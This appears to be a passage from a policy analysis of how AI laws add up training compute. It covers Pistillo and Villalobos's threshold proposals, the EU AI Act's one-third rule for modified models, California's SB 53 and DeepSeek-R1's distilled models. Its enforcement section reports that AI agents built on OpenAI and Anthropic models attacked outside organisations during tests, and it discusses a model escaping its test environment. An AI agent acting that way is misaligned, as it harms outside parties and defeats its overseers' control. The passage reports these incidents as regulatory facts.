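|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable improvement once it reaches about 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower it to 10²⁵, or cover every model whose teacher exceeds it |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20–76% less compute | Lower it to 5 × 10²⁵, or cautiously to 2 × 10²⁵ |
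| Using more inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

Their proposal on fine-tuning is the most useful for discreteness, because it applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they called disguised retraining, without counting every fine-tune. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and by the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

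They took the line from the Chinchilla paper, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which measured how a model's loss falls as its developers use more training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Pistillo and Villalobos assumed that it falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They put the ordinary variation in measured loss at about 1%, so they required a fall of about 2% to be confident that the model had really improved. The necessary increase in compute is then:

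0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is a 14.4% increase, which they rounded up to 15%. In the running example, the fine-tune uses 22% of the original compute, so it would count.

The precision of the 15% threshold is a little misleading. If measurements were half as noisy, a 1% fall in loss would be enough and the same formula would put the line at about 7%, while twice as much noise would put it at about 31%. Fine-tuning would be equally dangerous in either case. The formula also describes additional general training, whereas fine-tuning uses chosen data and can produce large gains in a narrow skill. A 15% rule would miss UL2R, a fine-tuning method that Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite, which greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

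Their illustration of the rule is also mistaken. They suggest that with a 15% line, models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would come within the American threshold of 10²⁶. But adding 15% to that training compute brings the total only to about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A fine-tune just over the line would push a model past the threshold only if the original training used at least about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

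The rule's phrase "in the aggregate" helps only if officials keep comparing the total with the first model's compute. If every modified model became a new starting point, six developers in a row could each add 14%, never reaching 15%, and together more than double the original compute. Officials would also have to count only the modifications in each model's own ancestry, because the 80,000 versions of Llama are mostly separate branches.

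The tenfold figure for the saving from reusing models comes from experiments with language models and reinforcement learning agents. In one language modelling experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A distilled version of BERT, an early language model, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, agents that learned from expert teachers, a technique called kickstarting, needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match agents trained from scratch. "Reincarnated" agents, which reuse an older agent's training, needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the previous agent but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

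These figures measure different things, including compute, training steps and the size of the finished model. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the compute to train only if it uses the same number of tokens. The results show that reuse can save a great deal, but they only weakly support any particular number in a statute.

The evidence on model expansion has a similar weakness. A developer using this technique adds untrained parameters to a trained model, then trains the larger model. One experiment saved 44.7% of the compute for BERT-Base and 22.5% for the medium-sized version of GPT-2. The 76% saving at the top of the range was for DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 59.9% on a GPT model and 39.2% on BERT-Base, so a legislature concerned with language models has little reason to use the 76% figure.

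The estimate for inference compute comes mostly from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson. For mathematics and coding the trade-off extends further, with 100,000 to a million times more inference compute replacing 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Here too the worked example has an error, calling an increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ operations three orders of magnitude when it is four.

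Much of this evidence comes from older models such as BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), which were trained with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. The savings may be larger or smaller for models near the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged that most of the experiments were not designed to measure the savings and called for better estimates.

Separate thresholds for separate techniques would also be difficult to enforce, because an official would need to know how a developer made a model before she knew which threshold applied. A developer might use several techniques together, and the proposal has no rule for combining their thresholds. If reuse saved 90% of the compute and expansion saved half of what remained, the equivalent threshold would be 5 × 10²⁴.

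### The dispute over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for using compute thresholds as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* develops this argument. Officials can verify a developer's compute figure after training. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold also leaves out universities and small companies. Exceeding the threshold should lead to closer examination, such as tests of the model, but should not by itself establish that the model is dangerous.

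Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the alternatives are worse for small companies. Without a filter, a government that wants to find dangerous models would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Other measures, such as the number of users, are often available only after release, when it may be too late.

The critics object to what the filter measures. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, observed that compute thresholds miss many improvements that add nothing to training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many methods applied after training improve a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than twenty times. It also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that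 rate, in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 6 × 10²⁴.

Dean Ball objects, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that compute thresholds create the wrong incentive. American banking law applies stricter rules to larger banks, and although this has its own problems, banks generally want to grow. AI companies want to spend less on compute. A compute threshold gives them another reason to find more efficient methods, which make the threshold obsolete. Ball thought a government would then face a bad choice. If it kept raising the threshold, it would regulate only the largest companies while others reached the same capabilities below it. If it left the threshold alone, it would eventually regulate much of the industry.

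The strength of the incentive argument depends on how burdensome a duty is. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and it thought at most fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds. If all fifteen had to report, each would spend roughly 330 hours a year. A company is unlikely to redesign a $100 million training run to avoid this much paperwork, especially when it already has a much larger reason to save compute. A requirement to get permission before release would give companies a stronger incentive to stay below the thresholds.

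The objection that thresholds miss dangerous models is more serious than the objection that they catch harmless ones. When a threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear the harmless models it catches, but nobody will test the dangerous models it misses.

How much the missed models matter depends on what the government is trying to find. *Transformer* defends thresholds as a way to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, and explicitly leaves aside what to do as smaller models acquire it. The defence is persuasive for that limited purpose, because new capabilities have usually appeared first in large companies' models, which are trained with far more compute than any sensible threshold. A compute threshold is much less useful for tracking a capability afterwards, when many people can reproduce it by distilling, merging and fine-tuning models.

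### Rules based on the size of the company

Some critics would rather apply duties to companies above a certain size. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for this because of a problem much like the discreteness problem. Different companies increasingly do the pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of a single model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another $40 million to pre-train, they ask, how much did the fine-tuned model cost? A developer may also combine components from several companies without being able to learn what each spent. DeepSeek's small models based on Llama and Qwen raise the same difficulty.

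Revenue is easier to assign because it appears in a company's accounts and does not require a history of the model. But it mainly indicates which companies can afford to comply, and is a poor guide to which of them have built something dangerous.

Appenzeller and Perault also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the start-ups a revenue test would exempt. The thresholds they discuss favourably are very high. One, from a Texas proposal, is $100 billion in annual revenue, two hundred times the figure in California, New York and Illinois. They consider a $5 million test in a Colorado proposal far too low. Their point about dividing up costs is still sound, but it does not require a threshold anywhere near $100 billion.

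A true entity-based rule would have an advantage over counting compute. If a law required every company with more than $500 million in revenue to assess the risks of all its AI development, officials would not need to decide whether a hundred fine-tunes were one step or a hundred. They could also examine merges, added tools and extra inference compute. The three state laws don't go this far, because a company counts as a large developer only if it has trained a frontier model, and its framework need cover only frontier models. A small model that a large company distils from a frontier model can therefore escape these duties even though the company is covered.

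The obvious weakness of entity-based rules is that they miss small companies. A start-up may have raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model before it has sold anything. SB 53 would still give it the basic duties of a frontier developer, but a law based only on revenue would exempt it. Using the previous year's revenue makes the problem worse, because that figure understates the current size of a fast-growing company.

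Collaborations without an owner are even harder to cover. Volunteers who take turns improving a published model may have no company, shared accounts or revenue. Including affiliates does not help, because affiliates are companies under common control, which the volunteers are not.

A legislature could cover more developers by imposing duties on any that exceeded either 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, instead of requiring both. In the example with two companies, the law would then cover a large firm that did only the fine-tuning, even though it used just 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would also cover a start-up that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations before earning anything. Two small companies that each did part of the work would still be exempt. The law would also cover many large firms that only make minor adjustments to other people's models, so the legislature would probably want to exempt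 small changes, and it would again have to decide how to add those changes up.

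## How the EU AI Act adds up training compute

The European Union's AI Act counts training compute by model, and its main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure. If one company does all the training, the compute it uses in later training is added to that of the first run. The Act is much less thorough when several companies train the same model in turn, because a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

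### Two levels of compute

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The legislators did not specify how much training makes a model general-purpose. In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supplied a figure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

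The Commission looked at eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and chose a typical value as its threshold. It treats this threshold as a rule of thumb. A model that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The Stack reported at the time that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

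The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. Article 51 defines a category of models "with systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3 70B, trained with about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two levels. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas California would need a new law to change its own.

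The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's published Q&A, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers that release a model for free under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

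A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. Providers allocate their computing before training begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, but it must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on its safety measures to escape the classification.

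The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The extra duties apply once the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation does not depend on how many steps went into a model or how small they were, so it is a useful backstop for models that became powerful through merging or distillation. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and it needs a provider on whom to impose the duties.

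### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission adds up compute over a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and excludes small experimental runs before it. Any later training by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with an April 2025 draft, notes that further training by the original provider never produces a new model.

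This settles a question that Executive Order 14110 left open in the United States. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the company must notify the Commission. It would still have to do so if it spread the fine-tuning over twenty monthly updates.

A provider might still dispute whether training after release counts. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission tells providers to track the total throughout the model's lifecycle, including while it is on the market. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because releasing a model halfway through training does not make it less dangerous.

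Treating all the training as one model also has an odd effect on deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout those models' lifecycle. A company that released a model in July 2025 and then trained it much further would apparently keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor with an equally capable new model would have to comply at once.

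The Commission has not precisely defined a "model". It concedes that merging, distillation and quantisation (storing parameters with less precision) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets the term broadly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the lack of a precise definition makes it unclear who counts as the provider of a modified model, and whether the Act covers some modified models.

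### What the annex counts

An annex to the guidelines explains how to calculate a model's total training compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Use of compute | Included in the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
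| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Testing a model without improving it | No |

For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training data written by a model) therefore counts towards the higher threshold but not the lower one.

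Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 billion tokens, and its developer keeps the best billion and fine-tunes the model on them. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, while the fine-tuning takes only 4.2 × 10²⁰. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the nine billion rejected tokens because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards all of the data, none of that compute counts. The distinction makes sense, though a developer who runs many small experiments may find it hard to tell which ones failed and which merely produced many rejects.

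The rule on merging counts the compute used to train the original models, which simpler ways of counting can miss. If a developer merges two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the result has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the merge itself takes almost no computation. The right total is less clear when both models are fine-tuned copies of the same base model, because adding their full totals would count the base model's training twice. The annex does not address this case, but it would be sensible to count that training once.

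The exclusion of teacher models is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, since a teacher model contributes to what the student model can do. A small model trained on the outputs of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher may have a total far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate it to impose the extra duties. The total also excludes inference compute after release.

### The one-third rule

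Recital 97 recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not settle when someone who does so becomes a provider. The Commission's answer is that a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses the test

M > C₀ / 3

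where M is the compute used for the modification and C₀ is the training compute of the original model.

The threshold is a fraction because the same fine-tune takes more compute on a larger model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes ten times as many operations as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same tokens. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations could therefore cover a fine-tune of a large model but not a similar fine-tune of a small one.

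The Commission had two reasons for setting the fraction so high. First, under a principle of EU product law, a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type, and the Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly. Second, it wanted to protect small developers. In its answers to common questions, it says the high threshold is meant to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach one-third, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

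Under this rule, a student who fine-tunes a large model does not inherit all its developer's duties. Even a modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold only has to document the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of risk duties.

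The Commission's one-third threshold is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, and they meant their figure to cover fine-tunes in the aggregate. The threshold is also a poor guide to small changes that do a lot of harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) mentions fine-tuning that degrades a model's safeguards. Such a change may matter a great deal to public safety while using far less than a third of the original compute.

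### Three firms in a row

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-third of which is 2 × 10²⁵. Three unconnected firms then modify it in turn, each using 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and starting from the previous firm's published version.

| Developer | Running total in FLOP | Addition as a share of the first model | Addition as a share of the version it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | 6 × 10²⁵ | | |
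| First firm | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 25% |
| Second firm | 9 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 20% |
| Third firm | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 25% | 17% |

None of the firms becomes a provider under the one-third test, though together they have added 75% to the original compute. The original company still has duties for the model it released, but under the test nobody has to evaluate the final version.

The European Commission compares each modification with "the original model" but does not define that phrase for a chain of modifications. In this example, it most likely means the pre-trained model, because the first firm did not change that model enough to become the provider of a new one. If the first firm had used more than a third of the original compute, its version would have counted as a new model, and the second firm could plausibly have treated that version as the original.

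The choice makes no difference here, since every firm stays below one-third on either reading, but it matters in longer chains. If officials always compare with the first model, eight firms that each add just under a third can raise the total to about 3.7 times the original compute. If they compare with the latest version, each firm can add more than the previous one, and eight firms can raise the total to almost 10 times the original.

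The Commission's reasoning suggests that somebody should examine the third firm's model. The Commission justified imposing risk duties on large modifiers partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of more than one-third will change the risk. Together, the three firms have added more than twice that much. The original provider might have foreseen each change separately, but it is much less likely to have foreseen all three together.

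The annex would add up compute across the whole chain, because a model that starts from existing parameters is also assigned the compute used to train them. The third firm's model would therefore have a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times the threshold for systemic risk. But that total applies to the model, while the one-third test counts only the compute each modifier used. California's SB 53 has much the same gap, since a model's total compute can exceed the threshold even if no single developer's compute does.

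The Commission could try to fill the gap by arguing that one of the firms made a significant change despite using less than a third of the compute, since the test is only indicative. That argument would be difficult if each change was modest and only the combination was significant. Designation would not help much either, because the law already presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the gap is the lack of a provider.

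If one firm had made all three changes, it would have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 75% of the original compute. The Commission would presumably treat the changes as one modification and the firm as the provider of a model with systemic risk. The firm would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. However, the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", and the rule that joins successive rounds of training applies to a provider's own model. A firm that had released three versions a year apart might claim to have made three modifications of 25% each. The Commission would probably reject that claim, because accepting it would defeat the purpose of the test, but the text does not rule it out.

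If the original company did the same extra training, there would be no new provider and no need for the one-third test. The company would have to update its documentation and continue assessing the model's risks.

The rule works better on larger contributions. In the first section's example, five developers each add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same model, for a total of 2 × 10²⁵. The second developer doubles the compute and so becomes a provider. The third brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and, by the annex's method, must notify the Commission. Whether the fourth and fifth become providers depends on whether "original" refers to the first model or the latest version. Each adds 100% of the first model's compute, but the fourth adds exactly one-third of the latest version's and the fifth a quarter, neither of which exceeds the one-third threshold.

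The Commission says that when several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, or possibly the consortium itself. This rule would work for a joint research project, but not for unconnected firms like the three in the example.

### Compute figures that nobody else can check

To apply the one-third test, a modifier must know how much compute went into the original model. If the modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

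These fallback values can reverse the result. If the three firms in the example could not find out that the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would drop from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each firm, having used 1.5 × 10²⁵, would become a provider. The difference is even greater for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where one-third of the actual compute is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 66 times the fallback value.

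With a low fallback, modifiers gain nothing by not knowing the original model's compute. But a company can impose duties on its customers by keeping its compute figures secret, and the documentation rules do not ensure that customers get these figures. According to the European Commission, a provider's technical documentation for the authorities includes the computational resources used in training. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers matters such as its architecture, parameters and training data. A modifier who learns the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) can estimate the compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, which the annex recommends for many language models.

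Later firms in a chain have less information about the compute already used. A modifier who stays below one-third is not a provider, so the guidelines do not require it to document its work for the next firm. If officials compared each change with the latest version, the third firm might know the compute of the original model but not how much the first two firms had added.

Even a careful estimate can be quite far off. The annex lets developers calculate compute from the model's design or from their hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the time in use, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. It accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore have taken only 4.2 × 10²⁵. One-third of that is 1.4 × 10²⁵, which all three firms in the example would exceed. Similarly, a developer could honestly report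 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

Providers must record their assumptions, so officials can check them later, but the developer first judges whether a duty applies. This matters less for the largest models, whose totals are far above 10²⁵, than for modifiers, whose duties may depend on two uncertain figures.

The guidelines are also not legally binding. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* argues that recital 97 and the definition of a provider together support the view that anyone who places a modified model on the market may become its provider. A court could accept a broad version of this argument, which could make many more modifiers responsible, or it could decide that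 the Commission went too far in treating a large fine-tune as a new model.

The Commission could avoid some of these difficulties by comparing what the models do. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses this approach. An evaluator can compare the two models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The alternative, which the Commission chose, is to use a proxy such as the compute or data in the modification. Comparing the behaviour of the first model and the third firm's version would work without a record of the steps in between. But somebody would have to run the tests, and if every small modifier had to do so, the rule would lose the simplicity that made compute attractive.

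Regulators could also make the original developer responsible for what others do with its model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers requiring original developers to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute, or to withdraw access from customers who break the rules. This could work when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add up the compute each customer uses. It would help little once the developer has published the parameters, since anyone can then train a copy elsewhere.

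### Enforcement since August 2026

Both compute levels appear to remain in place in late 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the indicative threshold for such models. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as practice and technology change, but there is no sign yet of a replacement for the July 2025 text or the one-third rule.

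The larger change is that the Commission can now enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to test models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fixed amount matters for small modifiers that become providers. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €15 million, even though 3% of its turnover is only €60,000.

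The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so a model's classification already affects what the office asks.

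In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. Agents built on both companies' models had attacked outside organisations during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argued that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market.

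This dispute affects when the duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, yet a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The Commission can therefore learn that a very large model is being developed without yet being able to enforce all the safety duties. If courts uphold the official's interpretation, an escape during testing could bring those duties into force before the developer has released anything.

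Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports but that she still lacked an overall picture. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

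The publicly reported requests concern security, testing, copyright and incidents. None appears to challenge a compute estimate or treat a downstream modifier as a provider. If officials sometimes learn about incidents at two of the world's best-known AI companies from newspapers, they are unlikely to notice an obscure firm's fine-tune unless somebody tells them. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. A complaint from one of those companies may be the Commission's best chance of finding out about a chain of small modifications.

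## DeepSeek-R1 and the models derived from it

The earlier examples of chains of developers were hypothetical, but a real one emerged in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 and six smaller models. DeepSeek had made the smaller ones by training models from Alibaba and Meta on answers generated with R1. Alibaba and Meta did not need to coordinate with DeepSeek, or even know about its plans, which is what Scherer means by discreteness. Every model in the family fell below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the division of the work among three companies is only a small part of the reason.

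### From V3 to R1

The family starts with DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the model into many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that V3 uses 8 of 256 experts at a time, so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of

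6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and about 3% of California's 10²⁶. The formula requires the number of active parameters, so an official who mistakenly used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ for V3, six times the EU threshold.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned V3 into a model that reasons at length before it answers. The team trained the pre-trained version of V3 on problems in mathematics, coding and science, using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To produce R1, the team added training on a few thousand readable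 examples, followed by more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and a final round of reinforcement learning.

All of this, including the work on R1-Zero, took 147,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V3 had taken 2.788 million hours, so R1 added about 5%. If an hour of R1's training involved as many operations as an hour of V3's, R1 added about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴. The true figures are probably lower, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text.

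Up to this point the work was not discrete, since one company did all of it to a single plan.

### Distilling R1 into other companies' models

DeepSeek then fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples. It released the resulting models without applying reinforcement learning to them, a step Guo and colleagues left to the wider research community.

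The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B is the best documented of the six. DeepSeek gave no scores for the original Qwen2.5-32B, so the nearest comparison is with a copy that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
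| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

On the AIME, the distilled model closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the other two. Its gain over the original Qwen model was probably even larger, since reinforcement learning usually raises such scores.

Distillation made the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, good at competition mathematics without making it generally advanced. It scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024, but only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

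The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens altogether. DeepSeek went through them two or three times. Assuming three passes, or 12.9 billion tokens, distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Alibaba had pre-trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). That took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the distillation used about 0.07% as much compute. Creating the samples took another 5,000 hours of processor time, or perhaps 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even with that included, DeepSeek used only about 0.25% as much compute as Alibaba.

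### Who would have duties

Neither the EU's nor California's duties for such models were in force in January 2025. The table applies their current rules to the same steps, assuming the developers offer the models in both places.

| Step | Developer | Compute added, in FLOP | Duties under the AI Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Basic | None |
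| Turning V3 into R1 | DeepSeek | About 1.7 × 10²³ | Basic | None |
| Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Basic | None |
| Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Probably none | None |
| Small later changes | Outside users | Usually very little | Probably none | None |

"Basic" means the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, though open-source releases are exempt from some of them. DeepSeek would have become the provider of the distilled Qwen model under the one-third rule only if it had used more than about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 460 times what the distillation took. No developer in the chain comes near California's threshold.

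### Reuse and efficiency

A model can stay below a compute threshold because its developer reused other people's work, or because somebody found a way to train good models with less compute. A rule that adds up the compute used throughout a model's lineage can cover the first case if the total exceeds the threshold. It cannot cover a model whose total is still below the threshold, so more efficient training calls for a different response.

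The distilled Qwen model is mostly an example of efficiency. Adding the full compute of its teacher (3.5 × 10²⁴) to that of its base (also 3.5 × 10²⁴) gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the 10²⁵ threshold. Only the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model is close to the threshold. If Meta trained its base on 15.6 trillion tokens, like the earlier Llama 3 models, the base and the teacher together used almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 30% error that the Commission allows could put the total above or below the threshold.

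V3 shows how quickly efficiency can change which models a threshold covers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 did much better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on multilingual, coding and mathematics tasks. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and pre-training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3. The law would therefore presume systemic risk for Llama 3.1 405B but not for V3, the stronger model in those tests, even though DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch and did not divide the training among developers.

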